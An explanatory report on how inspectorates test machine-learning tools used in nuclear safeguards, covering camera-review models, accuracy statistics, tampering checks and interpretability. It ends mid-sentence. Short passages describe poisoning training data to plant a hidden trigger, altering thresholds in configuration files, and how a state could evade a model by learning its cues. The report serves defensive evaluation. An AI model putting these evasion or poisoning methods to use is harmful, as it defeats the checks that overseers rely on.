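# Verifying a machine-learning safeguards system by testing how it decides

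## Nuclear safeguards and the machine learning used in them

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which an inspectorate checks that nuclear material stays in declared, peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, applies them worldwide. Euratom inspectors, who belong to the European Commission, apply them inside the European Union, where IAEA inspectors also work. Reviewing the resulting camera footage, radiation readings and documents takes a great deal of staff time, and both inspectorates have begun to sort some of this data with machine learning: software that takes its rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. An inspectorate that relies on such software needs grounds for doing so. It needs evidence that the results are right, that nobody has altered the software and, as far as anyone can find out, how the software arrives at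 a decision. (AI companies also use the word "safeguards" for the filters on their products; here it has its nuclear meaning throughout.)

### What inspectors verify

Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it holds, where it keeps it and what its nuclear facilities do. Inspectors then look for signs that declared material has gone missing, that a declared plant has been put to another use, or that the state has material or activities it never declared. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025. In the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA covers only selected facilities. The IAEA counted 3,136 verifications in the field in 2023, but most facilities still have no inspector present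 on most days, so records and instruments have to cover the gaps.

The accounts of nuclear material work much like a warehouse inventory. The operator, meaning the company or state body that runs the facility, records the opening stock for a period, everything that comes in and everything that goes out. Inspectors compare the books with what they measure:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

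Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and measures 408.9 kg at the end. According to its records, it should have 410 kg, so 1.1 kg is unaccounted for. That gap is ordinary if the combined measurement uncertainty is about 1 kg, but the operator has to explain it if the uncertainty is only 0.2 kg. The IAEA routinely does this evaluation for every plant that handles material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, and has a stock or throughput above one "significant quantity". That is roughly the amount that could be made into a nuclear explosive, which for plutonium is 8 kg.

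Cameras and seals help inspectors show that nobody has touched a store of nuclear fuel since they counted it, so they don't need to count it again. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. An explainer from Georgia Tech describes it as a chain of verification over time, which breaks when someone removes a camera or opens a seal. The often-repeated figure of "over 1,300" IAEA cameras dates from 2021, when the IAEA maintained 1,378. By its own count, it maintained 1,414 in 2022. In 2023, it maintained 1,376 and verified 26,000 seals.

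Inspectors identify nuclear material by measuring its radiation. Radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the peaks in a gamma spectrum (a count of rays at each energy) identify the isotopes present and help to show their proportions. Spent fuel under water also gives off a blue glow, called Cherenkov light, whose pattern helps inspectors tell a real fuel assembly from a dummy or from one with rods missing. Methods that leave the material intact are called "non-destructive assay", and the IAEA used 1,056 such systems in 2023. Inspectors also use laboratory samples, satellite images and published documents. Combining sources makes up for the weaknesses of each. For example, inspectors need a measurement to establish what was in a container that a camera recorded leaving a building.

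### From a camera image to an inspector's judgement

Camera review is the most developed use of machine learning in safeguards. At power stations with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, operators move spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage in large shielded containers called casks. Spent fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors want to account for every cask movement. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reports that inspectors at some facilities spend several person-days reviewing a single month of video. They usually use motion detection to help, but it marks any change in a chosen part of the picture, so a passing worker or a lamp being switched on can trigger it as easily as a cask can.

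A neural network offers a more selective filter. A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, which the network passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The last layer produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly the image matches the category "cask". In a convolutional network, the usual type for images, many layers apply the same small set of weights at every position, so they can detect an edge or a curve anywhere in the frame.

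The weights come from training. People label each image in a set as containing a cask or not. The training program computes the network's score for each image, measures how far it is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions, the program freezes the weights, and the result is the model. Nobody writes down what a cask looks like. The model's rule is spread over a very large number of weights, often millions, and people cannot work it out by reading them, so engineers call such a model opaque.

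Suppose that a cask leaves the pond one night. The images travel over a data link to the IAEA, where dedicated servers automatically run the model on them. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) sets out this arrangement for the IAEA's own system. In a simple version of the next step, the model gives the images a score of 0.94, which is above the inspectorate's threshold of 0.80, so the software selects the episode for review. The IAEA's review program, Next Generation Surveillance Review, flags the event and can fill in a draft report from a list of predefined activities. An inspector then opens the images, works out what moved, and compares it with what the operator declared. The matter is probably closed if the declaration lists a cask transfer that night; otherwise, the inspector will have to question the operator.

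The software can miss a relevant event (a missed detection) or flag an irrelevant one (a false alarm). Raising the threshold for flagging tends to reduce false alarms but increase missed detections. Suppose six months of footage contains 1,000 movements, ten of them cask transfers. At a threshold of 0.50, the software might flag all ten transfers plus ninety irrelevant movements, which would take the inspector a long morning to review. At 0.90, it might flag only eight transfers plus five irrelevant movements, and nothing on the inspector's screen would show that two transfers were missing. An IAEA working group had this imbalance in mind in 2021 when it asked developers to penalise missed detections in particular (Sokolov, 2021, *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification*).

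Published evidence on accuracy is limited. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* (Thomas, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2021) reported a mean average precision of 92.9% on 475 surveillance images in an early trial by the IAEA with two American laboratories, Brookhaven and Sandia. This measure combines the share of casks the model found with the share of its detections that were correct, over a range of thresholds, so it does not mean that the model found 92.9% of the casks. A test on 475 images of one kind of object is also only enough for a proof of concept. Three years later, Thomas and colleagues described the accuracy of the CANDU system as "far superior" to that of motion detection. But motion detection is not very selective, and the comparison does not show how many casks the new system misses.

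Training data are also hard to get. In *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory report, Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) point out that images relevant to proliferation are scarce because they are sensitive, there have been few cases, and a state could proliferate in many ways. They were writing about satellite images, but the difficulty must be at least as great inside a plant, where cameras mostly record declared, routine work. The 2021 working group proposed simulations and footage from similar facilities as substitutes.

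### The parties and what each has to protect

The inspectorate wants to detect diversion, but it also has to keep footage from inside nuclear plants confidential. It has a further reason to guard its model, because a state that knew the threshold, or which movements the model tends to miss, could use that knowledge to avoid detection. An inspectorate that has spent years on a labour-saving tool also has an interest in finding that the tool works, which is a reason to have people who did not build it do some of the testing.

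Operators want to protect their designs and security arrangements and run their plants without interruption. *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, an industry viewpoint in World Nuclear News, emphasizes reducing the operational burden and avoiding costly retrofits. An operator may also want to avoid attention to a bookkeeping error or a mishandled fuel assembly, even when nobody has diverted any material.

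Safeguards exist to check states. Most states have nothing to hide about their nuclear material, but the system has to work against any that do. Such a state could disguise a movement of material as routine or interfere with equipment on its own territory. Parada and colleagues add that states could use AI to forge satellite images, either to conceal their own activities or to incriminate someone else. States are also involved in providing the equipment that inspectors use. The IAEA reported in 2025 that national safeguards authorities and regional ones such as Euratom have supplied cameras for joint use with the agency and developed software for reviewing data from the field. This arrangement saves money but makes authentication important. Authentication is the process by which an inspector gains confidence that equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it.

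Software suppliers have code, trained models and training methods to protect, and sometimes disappointing test results. Many suppliers in this field are public bodies, such as the American national laboratories and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but some products are commercial. *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology* (Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, IAEA Bulletin, October 2022) mentions purchased tools with built-in AI that help the agency deal with cyberthreats and equipment tampering. Even software written in-house can contain outside components. The camera-review tool in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) adds a small classifier to an existing vision model, and anyone who uses such a component depends on the people who trained it.

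Testing brings these interests into conflict. A thorough test requires access to the model, realistic footage and knowledge of the threshold, each of which some party has a good reason to withhold.

### How far adoption has gone

Inspectors now use deep learning to review camera images in routine inspections, though at few sites. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised it at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. Validation means demonstrating that a system performs well enough for its intended use. The IAEA monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023. Euratom inspectors are rolling out the tool by Casado-Coscolla and colleagues in installations across the EU, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). A newer approach uses general models that handle both pictures and text, so a reviewer can search footage by typing a description.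 Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues tried this at a training exercise rather than a live inspection (*FatCat*, 2026).

Machine learning for radiation data has advanced more slowly. The 2021 working group considered models that analyse gamma spectra and Cherenkov images of spent fuel, trained and tested on simulated data. Sokolov said they were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments but not accurate enough for autonomous decisions. He also called these algorithms interpretable and justified by physics, which developers can rarely claim for camera models. Since then the IAEA has authorised a floating robot that photographs the Cherenkov glow in fuel ponds, and an Australian programme has written computer-vision software to help it operate on its own. The IAEA's 2025 account of its new spectrometers and other radiation instruments does not mention machine learning.

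Document search has a longer record, and its stakes are lower because an analyst checks each item before it counts as relevant. The IAEA's Open-Source Information System collects material from the web every day. Parada and colleagues describe prototypes that rank new documents by likely relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, from mining to waste. In 2025 the IAEA reported progress in using machine learning to collect and process such material, as well as an in-house chatbot for administrative support. Parada and colleagues also think machine learning could help with satellite images in the near term. The IAEA bought 1,768 satellite images in 2023, and software that compares two images of a site could alert an analyst to new construction.

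The evidence on machine learning for process data, the continuous readings of flows, weights and levels inside a plant, comes from research. Sandia, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested a range of methods, and Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2020) reported "various levels of success" in *Applied machine learning for next generation nuclear safeguards*. They judged that data-driven methods can outperform traditional ones, but conceded that operators find the results difficult to interpret. Traditional accounting is expensive and labour-intensive, but everyone involved can follow the calculation. In 2025 the IAEA still described its material balance work as reconciliation and statistical analysis.

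### The IAEA's 2025 workshop

In January 2025, the IAEA's Department of Safeguards brought 30 outside experts to Vienna for three days to discuss how AI could help with verification and what could go wrong. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (IAEA, 2025) summarizes the meeting. It is not binding, but the department intends to use it to inform its internal policies and guidelines.

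The summary says that AI's decision-making "may not always be fully explainable" and recommends rigorous validation of systems and their outputs. It does not make explanation a condition of use, but it advises the department to consider smaller and more transparent models for finding and classifying text, noting that they sometimes perform better as well. It also calls for quality controls on outputs throughout a system's life and, for satellite images, internal benchmarks that reflect the conditions of safeguards work.

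According to the summary, AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions, which are the IAEA's formal findings about a state. Humans must control the process as well as the findings.

Neither position is detailed enough to apply. The summary gives no error rate that a system must meet and no procedure for measuring one, so "rigorously validated" could mean anything from a demonstration on a few hundred images to years of parallel review. The rule about conclusions governs the last step, but a camera-review model is used much earlier. The model makes no recommendation about a state, but it selects the events that an inspector opens, so the person who draws the conclusion may never see a cask that scores just below the threshold.

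## Three meanings of "working properly"

An engineer who reports that a camera-review model works properly may mean that it is accurate enough for its task, missing very few cask transfers and raising a tolerable number of false alarms at the threshold in use. The engineer may instead mean that the server is running the program the inspectorate approved, unaltered. Or the engineer may mean that the model decides on the right basis, flagging a transfer because of something that belongs to the transfer rather than something that happens to accompany it. An inspectorate needs all three claims to be true and has to establish each one separately.

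### Why no claim implies another

Three invented cases show that one of the claims can be true while another is false. In the first, staff at a spent-fuel pond always switch on a lamp over the loading bay before they move a cask, so the lamp is lit in all 200 transfers in the training footage. A bright patch in a fixed position is a much simpler pattern than a cask seen from several angles, so the finished model scores images mainly by the patch. The inspectorate tests the model on 50 more transfers from the same pond, and the model detects 49. Then the lamp breaks, and the next cask leaves in poor light. The model scores the images at 0.30, below the threshold of 0.80, so no inspector opens them.

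Nobody had altered this model, and the test was run honestly. But the test footage showed the same lamp, so a model that recognised the lamp could have got the same result as one that recognised casks. If "accurate" means accurate under all conditions, the model never was, because it could not cope with a broken lamp, but nobody can test all conditions. The inspectorate has a result for the conditions in its footage, and knowing what the model bases its decisions on helps it judge whether that result will hold elsewhere, including where a state has changed the conditions on purpose, for example by leaving the lamp off after finding out about it.

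A model's grounds for a decision can be more or less relevant. A model that responds to the overhead crane instead of the cask is also using an indirect sign, but the crane is more relevant than the lamp because a loaded cask is too heavy to leave the pond without lifting gear. The lamp's connection to the cask depends only on staff habits.

*Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a similar, real case in medicine. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did very well at first, but much worse when researchers tested it on outside data. It had learned to recognise one X-ray machine, which was in an intensive care unit where most patients were at high risk, so recognising the machine often gave the right answer in that hospital.

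In the second invented case, a supplier's engineer updates an image-processing library on the inspectorate's server and tells nobody. The scores change in the third decimal place, but every cask still scores above the threshold and the model still responds to the cask itself. The system is accurate and decides on relevant grounds, but it is no longer the system that the inspectorate approved. The inspectorate tested the old version, so someone has to show that the results also apply to the new one. More seriously, anyone who can install this patch unnoticed can probably install a harmful one too.

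The third model is unaltered and responds to the right thing, but its developers set the threshold too high. Casks score between 0.85 and 0.93 on winter evenings, but the threshold is 0.95, so the software flags none of them. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, an assessment method by Smith, Martinez and colleagues from Sandia National Laboratories, lists badly set thresholds among the signs of a high-risk model. It also points out that systems often store thresholds in configuration files, where an attacker can change them without touching the model. A wrong threshold can therefore be a design error or a sign of tampering, and the inspectorate could not tell which from an accuracy test alone.

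Each of these cases fails one claim and satisfies the other two, so even two of the claims together do not establish the third.

### Four terms for checking a system

Engineers and inspectors already have standard terms for some of these checks, but most of these terms also mean something else in a neighbouring field.

| Term | Meaning for safeguards equipment | Who does it | Meaning elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
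| Verification | Checking that software does what its specification requires | Mainly the developer | Checking that a state keeps its nuclear commitments |
| Validation | Showing that a system performs well enough for its intended use | The inspectorate, preferably with testers who did not build the system | In "validation data", tuning a model during development |
| Authentication | Gaining confidence that equipment functions as expected and that nobody has tampered with it | The inspectorate | Checking a user's identity, as with a password |
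| Certification | Checking that equipment is safe to have in the facility and leaks no secrets | The host, meaning the operator or its state | Showing that a product meets a technical standard |

The second meaning of "verification" is the everyday one in safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) uses the word for establishing that states fulfil their treaty obligations. The engineering meaning is harder to apply once software learns from data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifying a physics program means finding and reducing the errors that arise when people turn a mathematical model into code. Validation then determines how accurately the program represents the real physics. A checker can compare the formula for material unaccounted for with the code that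 calculates it, but no such formula exists for recognising a cask. Developers can still verify the software around the model, including the training code and the program that resizes the images, but they have to rely on validation for the rule the model has learned.

The term "validation data" can mislead an inspectorate that is buying software. Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the weights on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings such as the number of layers, and keep the test data for the finished model. Wu and colleagues note that developers actually validate the model with the test data. A supplier's accuracy figure for "validation data" may therefore come from examples used to choose the model's settings.

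The definitions of authentication and certification come largely from arms control, where one country's inspectors measure another country's warheads. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms as in the table and warns against reading "authentication" in the password sense. Older documents can use the terms differently. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) reported that the IAEA then used "authentication" for checking that data were valid and "vulnerability assessment" for checking the equipment.

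Authentication also covers more than a search for tampering. Kouzes and colleagues required a system to have a correct design, match that design when assembled, function as designed and contain no hidden features that would let through material inconsistent with the declaration. They recommended simple, concise and well-documented software with nothing superfluous, so that an inspector could examine all of it. A neural network with millions of weights cannot meet that standard, however well documented, because a hidden feature could be spread across the weights in the same way as the legitimate rule.

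Certification protects the host, but it also gives the host access to the equipment, which Vavrek and colleagues call a prime opportunity for tampering. Under New START, an arms treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling it with an inspector present. The host also stored it between uses. Safeguards inspectors face a similar problem with instruments left in locked cabinets at a plant. Operators have less access to the IAEA's camera-review model because it runs on the agency's own servers, but they still control what happens in front of the camera.

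### What evidence supports each claim, and who needs it

Evidence of accuracy comes from running the system on events for which the inspectorate has ground truth, meaning correct answers established independently of the model. The results should give missed detections and false alarms separately, at the threshold in use. They should also report each difficult or rare condition separately, because a good average can hide a poor result for night footage or an uncommon type of cask. Access to the supplier's materials matters as much as the test method. Of the materials an assessor needs, Smith and colleagues give their top rating, "critical", to the training data, the evaluation data and the machine-learning source code. They rate documentation only "medium", so a supplier who provides a detailed manual but no data has withheld most of what the assessor needs.

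The inspectorate needs this evidence most, since a missed cask undermines its conclusion about the state. Operators need the part about false alarms because they have to answer the questions that follow.

The inspectorate shows that a system is unaltered by comparing it with a trusted copy. It can compare digital fingerprints of the files, check seals, or run a known-answer test, which feeds the system a fixed input and compares the output with the recorded one. A fingerprint covers only the files that someone thought to include. Vavrek and colleagues give the example of an attacker who leaves the analysis program alone but changes a setting that determines which library it loads. Higher confidence also costs more, and Kouzes and colleagues say that confidence never reaches 100%, whatever the parties spend.

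These comparisons also assume that the trusted copy was trustworthy. Smith and colleagues describe attacks on training data that make a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a chosen pattern. For example, a sticker on a stop sign can make a model classify the sign as a different one. If someone had done this to a cask model before approval, the model on the server would match the approved copy and still ignore any cask with the chosen mark. A state accused of diverting material would also want to know that nobody had altered the software to produce the accusation.

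Evidence for the third claim is the least settled. An inspectorate can separate the event from the cue it suspects the model may be relying on, for instance by filming the bay with the lamp lit and no cask, and then a cask transfer with the lamp off. This test is easy to run and convincing, but somebody has to suspect the lamp first. Other evidence comes from the model's intermediate results, or from attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the score. Smith and colleagues assess "model trust" separately from performance, since models can be wrong and still extremely confident. They rate a model as low risk on this point only if an expert in the subject has checked its explanations, it has defences against attack, and it provides a measure of uncertainty for each output.

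How much an inspector needs evidence of a model's reasons depends on the data. When a camera model flags a transfer, the inspector can open the images and see the cask, so the model's reasons hardly matter. They matter for transfers the model does not flag, because nobody opens those images. When a model flags an anomaly in thousands of readings from a reprocessing plant, the inspector may see nothing unusual in the raw numbers, so the reasons matter more. The operator also needs something more specific than a score of 0.94 to respond to, such as a statement that the level in one tank fell by more than the recorded transfer explains.

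### Interpretable models and explained ones

People could check the third claim directly if they could read the model's rule, but researchers disagree about how far to insist on readable rules. Developers can build an interpretable model by restricting it to a form people can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules or a sum of a few separate effects. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a second procedure approximates the model's behavior in terms people understand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

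Rudin argues that simple and complex models tend to perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, so opacity often brings no benefit. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, draws on more than 130 factors, yet three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates on data from one Florida county. However, this example is weak evidence about neural networks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and by Rudin's own account it is not a machine-learning model. Her work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid is more relevant. The algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from examining the models to find and correct errors in the data.

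She also argues that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must fail somewhere, and users do not know where. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well while giving the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data she worked with, so an explanation might include race as something the model relies on when the model uses only the other two. At the pond, an explanation could attribute a score to the cask when it came from the lamp, because the two always appear together.

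The first of these points supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rudin draws. An explanation can leave out a great deal and still be right about what an inspector wants to know, such as whether the score falls when the lamp goes out. The point about wrong reasons is more damaging, and critics have repeated it. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that a separate mechanism constructs these explanations after the fact, with no formal connection to the original model. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges the objection that any match with the system's actual reasoning is due to chance. Yet Rudin concedes that explanations have some use. She traces the fault in the pneumonia model to the word "portable" in the X-ray images and says that even an explained model would have revealed it.

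Other researchers doubt that interpretable models can do all that Rudin wants. According to *No silver bullet*, nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and even the usual examples, such as decision trees, need explaining. Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition, but she thinks each field can write its own. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that such models can't handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. That argument is weaker in safeguards than in medicine, because a state that wants to divert material might look for the cases in which the model fails.

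In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) quantify the disagreement. They trained opaque models on 13 real datasets, then rebuilt predictions from the explanations alone by adding up the effect each explanation assigned to each input. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the opaque models averaged 0.917, an interpretable additive model averaged 0.900, and predictions rebuilt from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averaged 0.895. They conclude that a user can keep the opaque model's accuracy and lose little of what the interpretable model would have shown.

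Selbæk and Hammer's result is evidence against the view that interpretable models predict as well as opaque ones, though the difference was small. It gives weaker support for relying on explanations of opaque models. A SHAP reconstruction can predict the outcome well without describing the model accurately, and theirs reproduced only about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' outputs. Additive explanations also cannot show how inputs act in combination, and Selbæk and Hammer think the opaque models' advantage came from such combinations. They say their numbers do not settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest a decision. A state facing questions about missing material would want to do both.

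The answer probably differs between kinds of safeguards data. Radiation spectra and plant readings consist of quantities with a physical meaning, so Rudin's case is strong there. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 paper on the same side of the debate, adds a reason to expect success: many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them may be simple. Her case is much weaker for camera images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, but she believes developers can build some of it in without losing accuracy. She also proposed that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, a rule an inspectorate could adopt for either kind of data.

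A readable model might also be easier to evade if its rule leaked. Rudin replies that people can game a system mainly when its designers chose poor measures, and that a good credit score, for example, improves only when the borrower becomes more creditworthy. In safeguards, how much a leak would help a state depends on what the model bases its decision on. The state could immediately defeat a model that relied on the lamp, but if the model relied on the crane, the state would still need to lift the cask. The inspectorate would have to keep the threshold secret in either case.

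## Testing results against known events

An inspectorate can test a model on events with known answers, such as cask transfers that inspectors have confirmed from other records. This doesn't require looking inside the model, so it works for opaque models as well as readable ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how many known events the inspectorate has and how closely they resemble the events the model will assess in use.

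### How many events a test needs

Suppose a model has a fault that makes it miss a fraction p of cask transfers. A randomly chosen transfer exposes the fault with probability p and passes without incident with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, these probabilities multiply, so n transfers all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. That leaves

chance of exposing the fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

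A fault that affects 5% of transfers has a 40% chance of showing up at least once in ten tests. In 59 tests the chance rises to 95%, because the probability that the fault never shows up is 0.95^59, or 0.0485.

If a model passes 59 tests without a miss, either its miss rate (the share of relevant events it misses) is below 5%, or it has had luck that occurs less than one time in twenty. Statisticians say that this result supports a miss rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 tests without a miss. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses, not the chance that this particular model's miss rate is below the limit.

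| Tests without a miss | Miss rate supported at 95% confidence | Time to collect at 20 transfers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | below 26% | 6 months |
| 59 | below 5% | 3 years |
| 299 | below 1% | 15 years |
| 2,995 | below 0.1% | 150 years |

The last column assumes a pond with ten cask transfers in six months, as in the earlier example. An inspectorate can go faster by using archived footage or pooling several ponds, provided the same model reviews all of them.

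A single miss raises the number of tests the inspectorate needs to support a miss rate below 5% from 59 to 93. The model that had learned to recognise the lamp found 49 of 50 transfers, or 98%, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of about 9%.

Published percentages can also make it hard to see how few cases were tested. In *Testing and Evaluation of Data Analytic Approaches for Nonproliferation*, Anderson, Stewart and colleagues (2023) compare a model that classifies spectrograms (pictures of how a signal's frequencies change over time) with a version designed to withstand noise. At one noise level, the scores were 84.38% and 87.50%. Apart from rounding, every score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/32, as it would be if each model were tested on 32 cases. If they were, the two scores at that noise level differ by one case.

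One transfer may fill hundreds of camera images, but they are not independent tests. If condensation on the lens hides the cask in one image, it probably hides it in the others too. An inspectorate should therefore count events rather than images, and decide beforehand what counts as detecting an event, for example at least one image above the threshold while the cask is in view.

The formula also holds only if the tests are a random sample of the events the model will face, but a state planning a diversion can choose when to carry it out. Suppose a model misses 1% of transfers, all of them in heavy rain. It will probably do well on 59 random transfers, but a state that discovers the weakness can wait for rain. Testers can treat rain, darkness and each type of cask as separate tests, but testing ten such conditions with 59 events each takes 590 events, and testers have to think of the conditions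 first. Random tests are even less likely to expose a rare hidden trigger that an attacker has planted.

Testing for false alarms is much easier, because uneventful footage is plentiful. The Joint Research Centre's *VideoZoom*, which describes a review tool of that name, puts the share of relevant images in a surveillance stream at less than 0.01%. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless measure here, because a model that never flagged anything would classify more than 99.99% of images correctly. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the irrelevant images would give an inspector about 100 false alarms for every relevant image, even if it missed nothing.

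### The Euratom camera-review tool

The Next Generation Model Trainer, which Euratom inspectors are now rolling out, makes it harder to collect enough tests, but there are good reasons for its design. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues found no pretrained models for the objects that matter in safeguards, and both the objects and the activities vary greatly between facilities. They therefore train a separate model for each camera and each "area of interest", the part of the picture where inspectors expect relevant activity.

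In each of these models, a pretrained vision model converts each picture into a list of numbers summarising its content, and the small classifier learns to sort those lists into relevant and irrelevant. Training the classifier takes far less data than training a whole network, because the vision model can already distinguish shapes and textures. An inspector can therefore teach the system to recognise a loading bay in use without labelling thousands of images.

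Two techniques reduce the labelling further. In active learning, the program asks the inspector to label the images that would help it most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence. In label propagation, it copies the inspector's label to similar images. Less labelling saves scarce staff time, since Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer and colleagues (2023) explain in *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* that the footage is too sensitive to outsource. They add that an interactive method gives the inspector control over what the model learns. But propagation can also spread a mistake. If an inspector labels a covered cask as irrelevant, the program may copy that label to every similar image, and a test that uses the same labels as ground truth will count the resulting misses as correct.

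Each model also needs its own tests. If the classifier at one pond passes 59 tests, that is little evidence about the classifier at the next pond, which learned from different images and perhaps from a different inspector. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If each camera had its own model, 59 tests per model would require more than 80,000 known events.

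Testing the training procedure is more practical. Inspectors could train models for a random selection of cameras, measure how often each model misses an event, and work out how often the procedure produces a bad model. That supports a claim about a typical camera but not about any particular one, so inspectors would still want some tests at sites where a miss would be especially serious.

Casado-Coscolla and colleagues ran a validation campaign for the tool at the nuclear inspectorates. The best-known performance figure is from the Joint Research Centre's *The JRC explains* (2026), written for the general public, which reports that the tool can cut the events for focused manual review from 700 in six months to 11, a 98% reduction, "while still spotting everything that matters". It also mentions lengthy testing and validation with inspectors after a quick initial round of training. It doesn't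 give the number of relevant events among the 700 or a miss rate, or describe how anyone checked the 689 events the tool set aside.

The reduction is good evidence that the tool saves time, but weak evidence about misses, because a model that overlooked half the relevant events would produce an even shorter list. Even if all 11 events were relevant and a full manual review had shown that the tool missed none, 11 successes would support only a miss rate below 24% by the formula above. The inspectorates may have much better evidence from other cameras and periods.

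Inspectors could look for misses by checking a random sample of the events that the tool set aside. What follows is arithmetic based on the published totals, not a result that anyone has reported. Suppose that five of the 689 events were in fact relevant. An inspector who opens n of them at random, never the same one twice, misses all five with probability

(689 − n)/689 × (688 − n)/688 × (687 − n)/687 × (686 − n)/686 × (685 − n)/685

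The inspector would have to open 310 randomly chosen events out of the 689 discarded (45%) for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five relevant ones. With the 11 events that the tool selected, that makes 321 out of 700, so the tool reduces the number of events to review by 54% instead of 98%. If only one discarded event were relevant, the inspector would have to open 655 for the same chance of finding it.

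Random checks are therefore an inefficient way to find a few misses in a single review period. A better approach is for inspectors to review several whole periods by hand before relying on the tool, then compare its selection with what they found. This shows directly how many events the tool missed, except for any the inspectors also overlooked. The manual review takes as much labour as the old method, but only for a limited time.

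The areas of interest are a further limitation that routine footage is unlikely to reveal. According to the Joint Research Centre's description of VideoZoom, filtering by area works for regular processes but may miss irregular ones, which can take place elsewhere in the picture. A classifier that examines only the loading bay cannot flag a cask that leaves by another door, but it could pass any number of tests on declared transfers, because they all go through the bay. VideoZoom instead detects changes across the whole picture. This produces too many events to view one by one, so the program arranges them in layers of summaries, and the inspector zooms in on anything that looks unusual.

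### When the data differ from the training data

Training a model on footage from the camera it will review reduces domain shift, the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Models for radiation data seldom have this advantage because real spectra with reliable labels are expensive to collect, so developers often train on simulations.

*Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy* (Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen, 2026) describes three forms of domain shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, for example when more of the sources are behind lead. In prior shift, the mix of answers changes, for example when all isotopes are equally common in the training set but the site handles mostly uranium. In concept shift, the same isotope produces a different spectrum, perhaps because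 the detector responds differently or the background radiation has changed. Concept shift is the hardest to correct without labelled data from the new setting.

Lalor and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States measured how much this matters. They generated about 1.4 million simulated gamma spectra covering 32 isotope classes and trained several kinds of neural network on them, including a transformer, which can relate distant parts of its input, such as separate peaks in a spectrum. They then tested the networks on real spectra from two handheld detectors, one with a lanthanum bromide crystal and one with sodium iodide. The table gives one transformer's share of correct identifications, averaged over ten training runs.

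| Training data | Lanthanum bromide | Sodium iodide |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated spectra only | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Simulated spectra, then adaptation with unlabelled real spectra | 0.904 | 0.905 |
| Labelled real spectra | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When trained only on simulated data, the transformer got about one in four real spectra wrong. Adaptation reduced this to about one in ten and required no labels for the real spectra.

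The adaptation uses the network's inner layers, which turn each spectrum into a list of features before the last layer chooses an isotope. If simulated and real spectra produce different kinds of features, the last layer receives inputs that it never learned to handle. The researchers therefore added a penalty, called the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two collections of features:

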